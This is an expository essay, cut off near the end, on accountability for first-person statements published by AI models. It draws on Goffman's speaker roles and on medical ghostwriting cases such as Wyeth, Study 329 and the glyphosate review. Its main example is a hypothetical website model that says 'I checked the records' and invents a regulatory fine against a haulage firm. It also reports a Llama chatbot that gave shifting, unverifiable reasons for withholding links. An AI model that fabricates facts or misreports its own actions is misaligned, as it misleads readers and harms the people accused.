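# Who Is Accountable for First-Person Statements an AI Model Publishes

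## First-person statements by AI models and the parties who could answer for them

A first-person statement by an AI model is a text in which the model speaks as "I", whether about the world, about itself or on behalf of someone else. Models now publish essays, apologies, accusations and factual claims in this form. Suppose a website for small investors runs a model that answers readers' questions in public. A reader asks about a haulage firm, and the model posts, "I checked the records, and this company was fined last year." No authority has ever fined the firm, but its customers have begun to call, and its owner wants to know whom to contact.

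Four parties could answer for the statement. The developer is the organisation that trained the model. The deployer, which courts often call the "operator", is the person or organisation that puts the model before the public or runs it as an agent, here the website. The user is the person whose prompt produced the statement, here the reader with the question. The fourth is the model itself. One party can have more than one of these roles. A developer that offers its own chatbot to the public is also the deployer, and someone who runs an agent at home and sets its tasks is both deployer and user.

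### What each party controls

The developer acts earliest and is furthest from the post. It chooses the training data and then trains the model towards the answers it prefers. *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), a legal article, cites three ways researchers have done this: giving a model a written "constitution" with instructions on how to respond to queries, having human annotators encourage the outputs that a company prefers, and writing detailed examples by hand and tuning a model until it matched their style. These methods shape the model's habits, but none of them involves writing a sentence about a haulage firm. The article also cites the legal scholar Larry Lessig, who argues that the law should not treat algorithmic speech as the speech of the algorithm's creators where no individual meaningfully programmed its substance in advance. Lessig is writing about free-speech protection,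 not fault, but his observation fits the example because nobody at the developer decided to accuse this firm. Somebody there may well have decided, however, how readily the model should admit that it has not looked something up.

The deployer writes the system instructions, which are standing instructions that the model receives along with whatever the user types. *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) lists samples. One calls for neutral, balanced language that avoids escalating tension; another, for a "playful yet capable" assistant, calls for light humour but no jokes at serious moments. These instructions govern manner, but a deployer can also write instructions about substance, such as never mentioning a fine without a link. Outside the instructions, the deployer decides which databases the model can search, whether a person reads a text before it appears, whose name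 appears on it, and how quickly it comes down. The website has the most control over publication. The haulage firm would not have lost a customer if the model had produced the same false sentence only in private testing.

The user controls the prompt. A user who asks "Is this firm sound?" and one who asks "Write that this firm broke the law" might get much the same sentence, but only the second requested the accusation. A user can also copy the answer and post it elsewhere under their own name. This is adoption, which means making words one's own by presenting them that way, regardless of who or what composed them.

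Only the wording is left to the model. It generates the text piece by piece from the prompt, its instructions and what it learned in training. Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz note in *Chatbot apologies* (2025) that even the same chatbot will give different results at different times. So the developer, the website's operator and the reader did not know the sentence before the model generated it, and in this case nobody read it before it was public.

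### Three kinds of first-person statement

The haulage post contains two claims, one about the world (a regulator fined the company) and one about the model ("I checked the records"). If the website lets the model reply to the owner's complaint with "We are sorry, and we will correct this by tonight", that reply is an apology and a promise made on someone else's behalf. A person would have to check each of these three in a quite different way.

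Claims about the world are the easiest to check, at least in principle. The regulator keeps a register, and the firm is not on it, whoever or whatever wrote the accusation. But few readers will look, and a fluent, confident sentence gives them little reason to. *Upholding Epistemic Agency* (2026) proposes that automated speech in public debate should be answerable to grounds that others can challenge, rather than to confidence alone. In the haulage post, those grounds might be the regulator's name and a case number, which the owner could quickly dispute. Instead, the only support the post gives for a claim anyone could test is "I checked", which readers cannot verify.

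Whether the model searched a database is also a matter of fact, but the evidence is in the deployer's logs. A model's account of its own reasons is even harder to check. Magnus and colleagues reproduce an exchange from November 2024 in which a user asked a chatbot built on the Llama model for links to its sources. The chatbot declined and, when asked why, generated the explanation that links might violate copyright or look like endorsements. When the user objected that this made no sense, it withdrew both reasons and generated two others, that its training data contained no web addresses and that it had instructions not to give direct links. The user could not check the second explanation any better than the first, though it sounds franker, because checking either would require the training data and the system instructions, which the developer and the deployer hold.

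Reports of feeling are even harder to verify. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) describes conversations in which Anthropic's Claude produced stage directions such as "chuckles softly", which grew longer as the conversations went on and came to include "a sense of profound gratitude and possibility". Nobody could tell from a log whether anything in the model corresponded to those words. Current systems may word such reports differently from these older ones, but readers still see only the text.

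Apologies and promises need a different kind of check. Magnus and colleagues point out that an apology can be sincere or insincere but not accurate or inaccurate, so it cannot be checked against a record. Its value depends partly on who is apologising. They draw on the philosopher Nick Smith's list of twelve features of the weightiest kind of apology, two of which matter here. The party apologising must have the standing to accept blame because the wrong was its own, and it must commit itself to reform and redress. In one of their examples, from October 2024, a user opened a conversation with Microsoft Copilot by complaining that an earlier wrong answer had cost them $130. Copilot apologised and said it wanted to "help make things right", although nothing in the conversation had yet shown what the wrong answer was about. The user could not tell from those words whether anyone at Microsoft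 meant to make anything right. A promise raises the same difficulty more sharply. To know whether to rely on "we will correct this by tonight", the owner must find out whether the website gave the model any authority to make commitments on its behalf.

These kinds overlap. Magnus and colleagues allow that an apology reflects a record of past events, which may be wrong, so someone can apologise for something that never happened. Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, argues that ordinary statements resemble promises more than people tend to notice, since both always create commitments and entitlements between particular parties. On that view, a reader who relies on the haulage post has gained a claim against somebody. Löhr worries that with a chatbot it is unclear who that somebody is, and he calls this a "speech act responsibility gap".

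### Animator, author and principal

Part of the confusion comes from the word "speaker", which covers several roles. In *Footing* (1979), as reprinted in *Forms of Talk* (1981), the sociologist Erving Goffman distinguishes three. The animator is the "sounding box", the body or device from which the words come. The author chooses the sentiments and the words that express them. The principal is the party whose position the words establish, "someone who is committed to what the words say". One person usually fills all three roles in casual conversation, but a radio announcer usually voices a script on behalf of the station or the sponsor, and typically lets listeners suppose that he wrote it.

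The roles are easier to tell apart when a spokesperson speaks for someone. In March 2017 Donald Trump accused Barack Obama of having tapped his phones, and Obama's spokesman Kevin Lewis issued a denial. The philosopher Kirk Ludwig, in *Proxy Assertion*, uses the episode to explain how one person can assert something through another. Lewis repeated a prepared statement, so in Goffman's terms he was the animator, whoever drafted the text was its author, and Obama was the principal. If the denial had been knowingly false, the lie would have been Obama's. Ludwig makes this point about a spokesman for Richard Nixon who may well have disbelieved what he was saying. The arrangement works because the principal has authorised the spokesperson, and the audience knows this and understands what spokespeople do.

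Most press secretaries also take questions, and they choose many of the words in their answers themselves. Ludwig holds that the principal is then committed to the gist of an answer but not to every phrase. The principal may disown anything that goes off script, contradicts the brief, or is more detailed than the principal intended. When Sean Spicer, speaking for the Trump administration in April 2017, claimed that even Hitler had not sunk to using chemical weapons, people did not take the administration to be committed to the claim. A principal can also endorse a remark afterward, and Ludwig thinks silence may often amount to endorsement if the principal knows of the remark and has had the chance to reject it. He adds that vagueness about what a spokesperson may say is useful to the principal, who can clean up the record later.

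The invented post fits this scheme only in part. Its animators are easy to identify. *Determining Accountability in AI-Assisted Scholarship* (O'Driscoll and McGreal, 2026) applies Goffman's roles to AI-assisted academic writing and treats animation as a chain from the person typing, through the AI interface and the internet provider, to the publisher. It also lets several parties share any of the roles, which helps in deciding who counts as the post's author. The model composed the words. The developer had shaped its habits, the website had set its tone and the reader had picked the subject, but none of them had chosen the fine.

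The hardest question is who the principal is. The post appears under the website's name, and the website authorised the model to answer questions about companies. But it never authorised this particular answer, and by Ludwig's test it might disown the claim about the fine as a detail more specific than anything it intended. One could reply that the website set the model up to report on companies' records, and that the longer the post stays up after the owner's complaint, the more it looks like endorsement. The reader and the developer seem weaker candidates, since the reader only asked a question and the developer has never heard of the firm.

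In 2025 the BBC, on legal advice, cut the phrase "the most openly corrupt president in American history" from its broadcast of a lecture by the historian Rutger Bregman. O'Driscoll and McGreal argue that the cut made the BBC a joint principal of what listeners heard. If they are right, a website that edits its model's posts commits itself to them to some degree. The BBC case does not settle whether a website that never reads the posts commits itself to less.

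Philosophers disagree about whether an AI model can take a position. Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, argue that an entity can assert something only if the agents it deals with can sanction it, and that fine-tuned language models fail this requirement. Iwan Williams and Tim Bayne, in *Chatting with Bots* (2024), think the case for chatbot assertion deserves serious consideration, though they also find the objections weighty. Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, writes that most researchers on the subject treat the chatbot as a proxy for its owner, much like a press secretary, but he does not believe this closes the responsibility gap.

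Goffman observes that the "I" in a sentence is a figure, a character in the scene the sentence describes, and need not match whoever produces the words. Someone who says "I'm speechless," for example, is still able to speak. "I checked the records" presents a figure who searched, and the sentence reads the same even if no search took place. When a human spokesperson says "I", convention determines whom the word refers to. Ludwig notes that if Lewis had declared that "neither I nor any White House official under me" had ordered surveillance, his audience would have taken "I" to mean Lewis himself. Readers of the haulage post have no such convention, so "I" could refer to the model, the website, or a character described in the system instructions.

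The party that voices a first-person statement need not be the one that answers for it, whoever the "I" is. *Interactive Footing* (2007) analyses a story in which a woman called Ann repeats something her husband Don said. Don constructed the phrase, and he is the one who has to answer for it.

### Accountability, liability and moral responsibility

Asking who is "responsible" for the haulage post raises at least three questions. Accountability is the duty to explain a statement, correct it and bear the consequences if it is false or harmful. The usual academic definition comes from Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, which describes a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* sets these out as successive steps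 and calls giving reasons "answerability". The forum could be a court, a press council, the website's subscribers or, in a small way, the haulier, who can telephone.

When asked why it posted a claim, a model can generate an explanation that looks like giving reasons. But according to *Conversing with a Conversational Agent* (2026), such a system may produce a justification or acknowledge an error in words without bearing responsibility for those commitments in the human sense. Another party has to answer the questions and face the consequences, unless the law one day makes the model itself answerable. A Delaware proposal on companies run by AI agents has made that possibility less remote.

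Liability is accountability that a court can enforce. It depends on the jurisdiction, the type of claim and what the parties can prove, so it doesn't always match how well a party has answered for a statement. The website might explain itself fully, correct the post within the hour and still lose a lawsuit, or refuse all comment and win.

Moral responsibility concerns who deserves blame, which depends on what people knew, what they intended and what they could reasonably have done. The reader who asked an honest question deserves no blame. A manager at the website who disconnected the records database to save money, and left in place an instruction to sound certain, probably deserves a good deal. If everyone took sensible care and the false sentence appeared anyway, nobody is to blame, but the haulage firm still needs someone to issue a correction.

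### What the label "written by AI" leaves out

If the website now adds "Written by AI" beneath the post, the label more or less identifies the author in Goffman's terms, but not the principal. A note under a president's speech saying "written by a speechwriter" would be just as true, but it wouldn't help anyone with a complaint about the speech.

The same three words would fit a post that an editor had checked line by line, one that a user had all but dictated, and one that no human had seen. Some readers will take them as a disclaimer that nobody vouches for the contents. Others will assume that a company willing to label its posts must also stand behind them. The wording supports neither reading, and a website that does only what some labelling law requires may never have to choose between them. In O’Driscoll and McGreal’s account of scholarly writing, readers need to know who answers for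 a claim and where to turn when they want it explained or backed up. Srivastava (2025), in *Large Language Models Threaten Language’s Epistemic and Communicative Foundations*, warns that large-scale text generation can erode accountability and obscure intent and authorship, and proposes "hybrid authorship graphs", which model the humans and the language models behind a text. Unlike a single tag, such a graph could at least show that an editor was involved.

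Removing the "I" from a post would not show who answers for it either. *Breaking the Illusion of Identity in LLM Tooling* (2026) starts from the premise that first-person pronouns, apologies and hedges lead readers to see an agent behind the text, and sets out seven rules for suppressing them. "Let me read the file" becomes "Reading the file", and "Unfortunately, the test fails" becomes "The test fails". Under these rules, the haulage post might read "Company fined last year. Unverified." Perhaps fewer readers would then picture an investigator going through the records, but the firm's owner would still not know whom to write to.

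## Ghostwriting in medical journals: Wyeth, Study 329 and the glyphosate review

Some medical journal articles have listed several authors, most with a university or institute affiliation, who did little of the work. A ghost author writes a substantial part of a text but is not named on it. A guest author is named as an author after doing too little of the work to deserve it. The two often occur together, because a company that hides its own writer needs somebody else to sign. Lawsuits have opened company files on three well-known cases, and those files show in unusual detail who chose the words and who answered for them afterwards.

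### How Wyeth got its hormone articles into print

Wyeth, an American drug company, sold Premarin and Prempro, hormone pills for women after the menopause. More than 14,000 plaintiffs sued it over breast cancers that developed while women were taking Prempro. During the litigation, *PLoS Medicine* and *The New York Times* persuaded the court to unseal about 1,500 documents. Fugh-Berman (2010) used them in *The Haunting of Medical Journals* to reconstruct how the company's ghostwriting worked. She had first read them as a paid expert witness, but they are public and she quotes them at length.

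Wyeth decided on the message of its journal articles before they were written. Its marketing department held monthly meetings on publication strategy, and in 2002 management told the publication committee to increase the number of favourable articles and bring out at least one study a month. Wyeth relied mostly on DesignWrite, a medical communications firm, to write the articles. The firm also offered to help decide what data to present, choose the journals and recruit the authors. DesignWrite sent Wyeth a first draft and worked the company's comments into a second. The academic who was to sign the article first saw it at this stage. Any changes the academic wanted went into a third draft, which DesignWrite helped to submit.

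DesignWrite's writers also drafted replies to the journals' reviewers. When one reviewer wanted to revise a sentence about the lack of a definitive causal link between oestrogen therapy and breast cancer, the reply was that the change "is not justified".

In at least one case, the documents show how a message passed from a planning meeting into a published paper. At the meeting, in June 2000, someone suggested John Eden as the author of a paper questioning whether progestins, the hormones that Prempro adds to oestrogen, cause breast cancer. The ghostwriter's assignment included explaining why progestins might not be responsible. The paper was published under Eden's name in 2003 and included the statement that mechanistic studies "have not provided a physiologic foundation to implicate progestin" in the disease. A year earlier, the Women's Health Initiative, a large randomised trial, had found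 that hormone therapy increased the risk of breast cancer.

DesignWrite said it produced over 50 peer-reviewed publications and more than 50 abstracts and posters on the Premarin products between 1997 and 2003. It charged $25,000 for each of four reports on trials of low-dose Prempro. Wyeth also assigned it 20 review articles in 1997. DesignWrite charged $20,000 for a review article, later $25,000, and $4,000 for an abstract. The academics who signed got a publication, but Fugh-Berman found no evidence that they were paid for signing.

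Some of the academics did more than sign. DesignWrite approached Sandra Leiblum about a paper on menopause and sexuality. Karen Mittleman, who supervised the firm's writers, told her that "we become your postdocs" and that she would have complete editorial control. Leiblum asked whether she would be "more of an 'editor' rather than the major writer". She found factual errors in the material and too much emphasis on hormones, and agreed to be an author only after the firm had made her numerous changes. Another academic tried unsuccessfully to credit the ghostwriter as a coauthor.

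The academics had some control, but Wyeth and DesignWrite generally accepted only revisions that kept the marketing message. One author could shorten a paper on bone loss for a practical audience as long as it still presented hormone therapy as the most cost-effective way to prevent bone loss. Wyeth could also reuse a draft from before any academic had revised it. Gerald Burr of Wyeth told a colleague that new authors could start from Mittleman's earlier version of an article and modify it under their own names, because "Wyeth owns Karen's draft, not the final publication".

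In Goffman's terms, DesignWrite was the author of most of the words and Wyeth was the principal, but readers took the academic to be both. The printed notices encouraged this mistake. In 2001 Wyeth paid $413,140.60 for a meeting on breast health, a journal supplement based on the meeting, and the accreditation that let doctors use the supplement for continuing education. The supplement, which went to 128,000 physicians, acknowledged an "unrestricted educational grant" from Wyeth and carried a disclaimer that the opinions were the authors' and not necessarily the company's. It did not mention DesignWrite, which received $25,000 per article. Each notice may have been defensible, but a physician who read both carefully would have been more misled about where the articles came from than one who read neither.

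Fugh-Berman concludes that such articles "almost certainly" contributed to the use of hormones by millions of women who had no medical reason to take them. The documents prove how Wyeth made the articles, but it is harder to establish how many prescriptions resulted, because doctors had believed in the benefits of oestrogen for decades before DesignWrite wrote the articles.

### Study 329

In July 2001 the *Journal of the American Academy of Child and Adolescent Psychiatry* published the results of a trial of paroxetine, an antidepressant sold as Paxil, in 275 adolescents with depression. The company now called GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) had sponsored the trial, known as Study 329. The psychiatrist Martin Keller of Brown University was the first of the paper's 22 authors. Its central claim was that paroxetine was "generally well tolerated and effective for major depression in adolescents" (quoted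 in Murgatroyd, 2026, *Formal Request for MEDLINE/PubMed Reevaluation*).

Who drafted the paper is still in dispute. *Judge Kills Lawsuit Against Infamous Study That Might Have Increased Teen Suicides* (Gizmodo) reports that litigation documents revealed the company had hired an agency called Scientific Therapeutics Information to write the first draft, and that the agency's writer and Keller contradicted each other about this in sworn depositions. The dispute matters because, as *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* (McHenry, 2010) notes, readers assume that the people who sign a paper were jointly responsible for designing and running the study, analysing the data and writing the text. *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (Retraction Watch, 2025) reports that the authors have denied that anyone ghostwrote the article, and that the researcher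 Jon Jureidini alleged in 2008 that at least 10 of the 22 authors had contributed nothing substantial.

The claim about the drug has held up less well than the claim about authorship. In 2015 Jureidini and others published a reanalysis in *The BMJ*, as part of a project that republishes abandoned or misreported trials. According to Psychiatric News' *Will Paroxetine Controversy Change Clinical Practice?*, they found that paroxetine did no better than a placebo on any outcome the trial had specified in advance, and that suicidal thoughts and behaviour and other serious harms had increased among the adolescents who took it. The reanalysts had obtained the original case report forms for 34% of the participants. *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD) within the Context of the Trial Reporting System* reports that this let them reclassify events they judged the first analysis had misclassified,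 such as suicidal behaviour counted as "mood lability". Keller and his colleagues replied that refinements in method now allow a better analysis of such data. That may be true for the side effects, but it does little to explain the finding on efficacy, which rested on outcomes the trial's planners had chosen.

New York's attorney general sued GlaxoSmithKline for consumer fraud in 2004. In 2012 the company pleaded guilty and agreed to pay $3 billion to settle federal civil and criminal charges, including that it had unlawfully promoted Paxil for adolescents and taken part in "preparing, publishing and distributing a misleading medical journal article". A *BMJ* feature quoted by Retraction Watch (2015) noted that none of the Study 329 paper's 22 authors had been disciplined and that the journal had not published even an erratum. When a campaign group asked Brown University to support a retraction,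 the dean of medicine refused. A university spokeswoman told The Brown Daily Herald (2013) that Brown had reviewed Keller's involvement thoroughly and impartially more than a decade earlier.

On September 30, 2025, 24 years after publishing the paper, the journal attached the first official notice to it. This was an expression of concern, which warns readers about a paper while a review continues. Weeks earlier, George Murgatroyd, a lawyer who had represented families of children who died by suicide after taking Paxil, had sued the journal's owner and its publisher, Elsevier, under a consumer protection law. Murgatroyd believes the suit made the journal act, and the timing supports him, though the journal has not explained it. Peter Doshi, a *BMJ* editor and long-standing critic of the study, complained that the notice did not describe the concerns.

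Judge Robert Okun of the Superior Court of the District of Columbia dismissed the suit in March 2026. He found in his *Order* (2026) that Murgatroyd lacked standing because he had bought the article for a book he was writing, not to test it on behalf of the public, and because the article was not a consumer good. Okun wrote that it made more sense to call Paxil the consumer good. He did not decide whether the paper was accurate, and Murgatroyd could refile. Retraction Watch reported in *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’* that Murgatroyd was still waiting for the result of the journal's review. The paper remained on sale with the expression of concern attached.

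### The glyphosate review

The third case ended in a retraction. In 2000 *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* published a review of the safety of glyphosate, the active ingredient in Monsanto's weed killer Roundup. Its three authors, Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro, did not work for Monsanto. They concluded that Roundup posed no health risk to humans. Other papers have cited the review more than 600 times.

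The New Lede's *Citing “serious ethical concerns,” journal retracts key Monsanto Roundup safety study* (2025) quotes an internal email from May 2000 in which a Monsanto official, Lisa Drake, thanked seven employees for three years of "data collection, writing, review and relationship building with the papers' authors". In 2015 the Monsanto scientist William Heydens suggested saving money on another paper by having the company write it while outside scientists "would just edit & sign their names so to speak". He added, "Recall that is how we handled Williams Kroes & Munro, 2000." Heydens was recalling events from 15 years earlier, but Drake wrote her email the month after the review was published and listed writing among the employees' tasks.

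Both emails became public in lawsuits over cancer. The one from Heydens had been available since 2017, but the paper was not retracted for another eight years. Martin van den Berg, one of the journal's chief editors, told Retraction Watch that no complaint had reached him until July 2025, when the researchers Alexander Kaurov and Naomi Oreskes asked for a retraction (*Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court*, 2025). The editors investigated within a month.

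Most of the reasons van den Berg gave in the retraction notice, published online in November 2025, concerned "the apparent contributions of Monsanto employees as co-writers", whom the paper did not list as authors. He questioned the independence and accountability of the three who signed it, and raised possible conflicts of interest. He also objected that the paper based its conclusion that glyphosate does not cause cancer solely on unpublished Monsanto studies, although other research existed.

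Kroes had died in 2006 and Munro in 2011, and Williams did not reply to the journal. His employer, New York Medical College, had said in 2017 that it found "no evidence" he had broken its rule against signing ghostwritten papers. Bayer, which bought Monsanto in 2018, pointed out that the acknowledgements thanked Monsanto scientists for "scientific support", and said in a statement quoted by Undark (2026) that their involvement "did not rise to the level of authorship".

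A large group of toxicologists wants the retraction reversed. In a July 2026 editorial, *Retraction of the landmark glyphosate safety publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro*, Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues argue that the editor showed neither fraud nor scientific error. They write that Williams, Kroes and Munro had disclosed the limits on their access to data, that later panels with fuller access reached similar conclusions, and that withdrawing a paper without scientific flaws is "censorship". They have a point about the science, since a false byline does not make glyphosate dangerous. But readers valued the review partly because three outsiders had apparently weighed the evidence. If Monsanto employees wrote much of it, readers were mistaken about that, even if the toxicology is sound.

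Some of the signatories also have a stake in the matter. One is Helmut Greim, whose 2015 glyphosate review is one of two papers that the publisher Taylor & Francis is investigating. Another is the current editor-inchief of the journal that published both. In the same 2015 email, Heydens had listed Greim, Larry Kier and David Kirkland as people whose names Monsanto might add to a paper. Kirkland told Retraction Watch (*Publisher investigating two more papers on glyphosate safety over ghostwriting claims*, 2026) that nobody ghostwrote his 2013 paper with Kier, in which the two had declared "sole responsibility for the writing and content". Bayer called the allegations absurd and noted that Greim's paper openly listed a Monsanto employee as a coauthor. An email proposing to use someone's name is weak evidence about a paper that had already appeared, and the investigation may clear both papers.

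### How common ghosts and guests are

Three surveys give some idea of the scale, although they measure different things. In a 1998 *JAMA* study, Annette Flanagin and colleagues asked corresponding authors who had done what on articles published in six medical journals in 1996. Of the 809 articles with responses, 19% had an honorary author, the surveys' term for a guest, and 11% had a ghost. Joseph Wislar and colleagues repeated the survey for articles from 2008. *Challenging Medical Ghostwriting in US Courts* (Bosch, Esfandiari and McHenry, 2012) reports that 21.0% of 630 articles in six high-impact journals had a guest, a ghost or both, down from 29.1% in 1996. The decline was in ghost authorship, while guest authorship was about as common as before.

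These figures depend on authors admitting what they had hidden from a journal. Peter Gøtzsche and colleagues (2007) avoided that problem by comparing the protocols of 44 industry-initiated trials, approved in Copenhagen in 1994 and 1995, with the resulting papers. They found ghost authors in 33 of the 44, or 75%. The study counted as a ghost anyone who had written the protocol, done the statistics or drafted the paper but was named neither on the byline nor in the acknowledgements. Under that definition, a ghost need not have written any of the published prose, and most were statisticians. Including people who were thanked but not listed as authors raised the figure to 40 of the 44, or 91%. The gap between the 75% and the 11% therefore doesn't show how many ghosts the surveys of authors missed, but the 75% does suggest that people who shaped industry trials often went uncredited. All three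 surveys describe papers from 2008 or earlier, and practice may have changed since.

### Naming the writer or suing the guest

The mildest remedy is to print the writer's name. A hospital team that runs a trial, holds the data and decides the analysis may still write slowly, badly or in a second language, and a professional writer can help it publish sooner and more clearly. Even Stern and Lemmens (2011), who favor legal action against guest authors in *Legal Remedies for Medical Ghostwriting*, are less concerned when the researchers keep this control, and would only have the article report what the writer did. Good Publication Practice, a set of guidelines for company-sponsored research first published in 2003, similarly accepts professional writers. It asks that papers disclose the writers' role and who paid them, and that the named authors have access to the data and direct the content.

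Open credit of this kind would have satisfied the academic who wanted DesignWrite's writer on the byline, but it works less well if it is vague. The terms "editorial assistance" and "scientific support" can both describe the work of someone who only corrected punctuation. Fugh-Berman calls the first a euphemism for ghostwriting, and critics of the glyphosate review say the second covered much more than minor corrections. Even full credit for the writer would leave out whoever told the writer what to conclude. Bosch and colleagues make a related complaint about journals' authorship rules, arguing that the marketing message is already in a draft by the time an academic revises and approves it.

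Editors and journals have recommended stronger measures for years. The World Association of Medical Editors recommends that a journal which discovers ghostwriting publish a notice naming the company and the academic who submitted the paper, and alert the academic's institution. *PLoS Medicine* has called for retractions and for bans on future submissions by guest authors. Stern and Lemmens found that universities and professional bodies had nevertheless imposed no serious sanctions, and they suggest three reasons. Journals earn money from selling reprints to drug companies. Guest authors are often eminent people who bring in grants. A university that punished them might also have to examine its laboratory directors and department heads, many of whom routinely sign papers because of their position.

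Stern and Lemmens propose fraud suits instead. Medical journals typically require each author to sign a form confirming that they contributed substantially to the work and helped write or revise it. They argue that a guest author who signs this form knowingly makes a false statement and gains a publication by it. The journal prints an article it would otherwise have refused, and subscribers pay for an article that does not meet the promised standard. By their calculation, if a subscription costs $100 and the journal prints 100 articles a year, each subscriber loses $1 on a ghostwritten one. The Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act, a US law best known for its use against organised crime, would triple that sum, and it could apply to a guest who had signed two articles for the same product. A class action could then combine all subscribers' losses. Each subscriber would not have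 to prove they had believed the byline, because the Supreme Court held in 2008 that it is enough if somebody else, such as the editor, relied on the lie and the plaintiff was harmed as a result.

Stern and Lemmens would use another doctrine, "fraud on the court", against drug companies that cite ghostwritten articles in court. It goes back to a case about a ghostwritten article on glassmaking. In 1926 the Hartford-Empire company was trying to patent a moulding method, and the Patent Office was sceptical. Hartford's employees wrote an article praising the method and got William Clarke, the president of a glass workers' union, to sign it. Hartford obtained the patent, sued a competitor, Hazel-Atlas, for infringing it, and won on appeal, where the judges quoted the article. Hazel-Atlas had suspected the article and interviewed Clarke, but he would not admit the truth, which came out years later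 when Hartford had to disclose its files in another case. In 1944 the Supreme Court threw out the judgment and the patent. Hartford protested that everything in the article was true. "Truth needs no disguise," the Court replied, and held that the article should have been judged as what it was, a brief for Hartford. The same reply would answer the claim that the glyphosate review should stand because its science was sound, although a court that cancels a patent and an editor who withdraws a paper are protecting different things.

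Bosch and colleagues, one of whom practises at a Los Angeles law firm, endorse the fraud theory but doubt that any firm would do so much work for damages of a few dollars. They would rather add guest authors to the suits that injured patients already bring against manufacturers. A doctor who relied on a false article may have harmed someone, and American tort law can hold people liable for careless statements that put others at physical risk. The extra cost would be small and the damages could be large. They also cite the False Claims Act, which penalises those who cause the government to pay false claims. Pfizer paid $430 million in 2004 to settle a case in which the allegations included paying doctors to put their names on ghostwritten articles about gabapentin. Still, when they wrote, Bosch and colleagues knew of no case that had named a guest author as a defendant, so guest authors had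 little reason to fear being sued.

### What carries over to text written by a model

Text written by a model can reproduce this arrangement in two ways. Suppose a professor has a model write a review article and signs it after a glance. The model is the ghostwriter, and the professor is the guest author, with little idea why the article cites one trial and not another. The website in the haulage example could instead publish under the model's name and use system instructions to make it favour certain companies. The model would then be the named author with no say over publication, and the website, like Wyeth, would be in control but hidden from readers. In either case, a reader cannot tell from the text whether the named party controlled its content.

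Unlike a model, a human ghostwriter can be a witness. In *Being the Ghost in the Machine*, Logdberg (2011) described under her own name what she had done in almost 11 years as a medical writer, including the occasional ghostwritten article, and why she had stopped. Lawyers questioned Mittleman of DesignWrite under oath. A model can generate an account of how it came to write something, but it may produce a new explanation whenever a user objects, as the Llama chatbot did when it gave one reason after another for withholding links, and nobody can prosecute it for perjury.

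This matters a little less than it seems, because the human witnesses were often poor. Clarke refused to tell the truth, and Keller and the agency's writer contradicted each other. The company's documents settled most of these disputes, as far as anything did. A deployer's prompts, instructions and logs could serve the same purpose for a model's text, if the deployer keeps them and somebody can compel their release.

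A ghostwriter can lose a job or a reputation, and by 2012 plaintiffs' lawyers had begun to name ghostwriting firms as defendants. A model has no licence or money to lose, so any penalty has to fall on a person or a company.

The last difference is intent. Wyeth's marketers chose the message about progestins before anyone wrote the paper, and every guest author who signed a false authorship form knew it was false. Fraud requires that kind of knowledge. A professor who declares a model's review to be his own work has it, so Stern and Lemmens's argument would apply to him with little change. It would not apply to the website whose model invented a fine for a haulage company, because nobody there planned the accusation or knew it was untrue.

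## Why journals refuse to list an AI model as an author

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within weeks researchers began naming it as an author. A December preprint about its performance on the US medical licensing exam listed it as one of 12 authors. In January 2023, an editorial on nursing education listed it as an author alongside an academic, Siobhan O'Connor. The chatbot had produced some of the text, unlike the guest authors on Wyeth's papers.

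Journals responded the same month. *Nature* ruled that no language model could be a credited author, because authorship carries accountability for the work. It told researchers to record any use of one in the methods or acknowledgements. *Science* went further and banned text from such models, but it relaxed the ban later that year and now asks authors to declare the help. In February the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journal editors, also ruled out AI authors. Most publishers now follow COPE, according to *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026), a post on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity. The post quotes COPE as saying that AI tools cannot take responsibility for a paper and, because they are not legal entities, cannot declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright and licences.

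### The four criteria for authorship

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations many medical journals follow, has a fuller answer. ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors* lists four criteria, and an author has to meet all of them:

1. A substantial contribution to conceiving or designing the work, or to acquiring, analysing or interpreting its data.
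2. Drafting the text, or revising it critically for important intellectual content.
3. Approving the final version before publication.
4. Agreeing to be accountable for every aspect of the work, which includes making sure that somebody investigates and resolves any questions about its accuracy or integrity.

A model can meet the first two criteria, since current models can analyse a dataset or find a proof and then write the paper. It is less clear whether a model can meet the third, approval of the manuscript. A model will generate an answer if someone asks whether it approves, but an author's approval matters because withholding it can stop publication. Sandra Leiblum, one of the academics DesignWrite recruited, held out until the firm had made her changes. If a model refuses, the user can run the prompt again or submit the paper anyway. Perhaps a laboratory could build a system that sent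 nothing to a journal without the model's consent, and then it would be harder to say that the model had not approved.

The fourth criterion, accountability, is the one that excludes models. ICMJE says, without further argument, that chatbots "cannot be responsible for the accuracy, integrity, and originality of the work." Accountability partly means explaining the work, and a model might do this better than some human coauthors because it will answer questions at any hour. But ICMJE also expects authors to make sure doubts are resolved, which may mean going back to the raw data, asking the journal for a retraction or accepting the blame. It wants the corresponding author, who deals with the journal, to remain available after publication to respond to critics. By then the developer may have withdrawn the model, and no university can discipline it.

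COPE's legal reason seems weaker because legislators could change the law, and a proposal in Delaware to let people sue a company run by an AI agent would be a step toward that. Even if a model could legally sign a copyright form, it still could not go back and check a laboratory notebook.

Human authors can fail this test too. Nobody who signed the glyphosate review answered the journal's questions, but the editor knew whom to ask.

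### What ICMJE has asked for since January 2026

ICMJE excluded chatbots from authorship in 2023. In January 2026 it added a section on AI, Section V, to its recommendations (ICMJE, 2026). The section covers reviewers and editors as well as authors.

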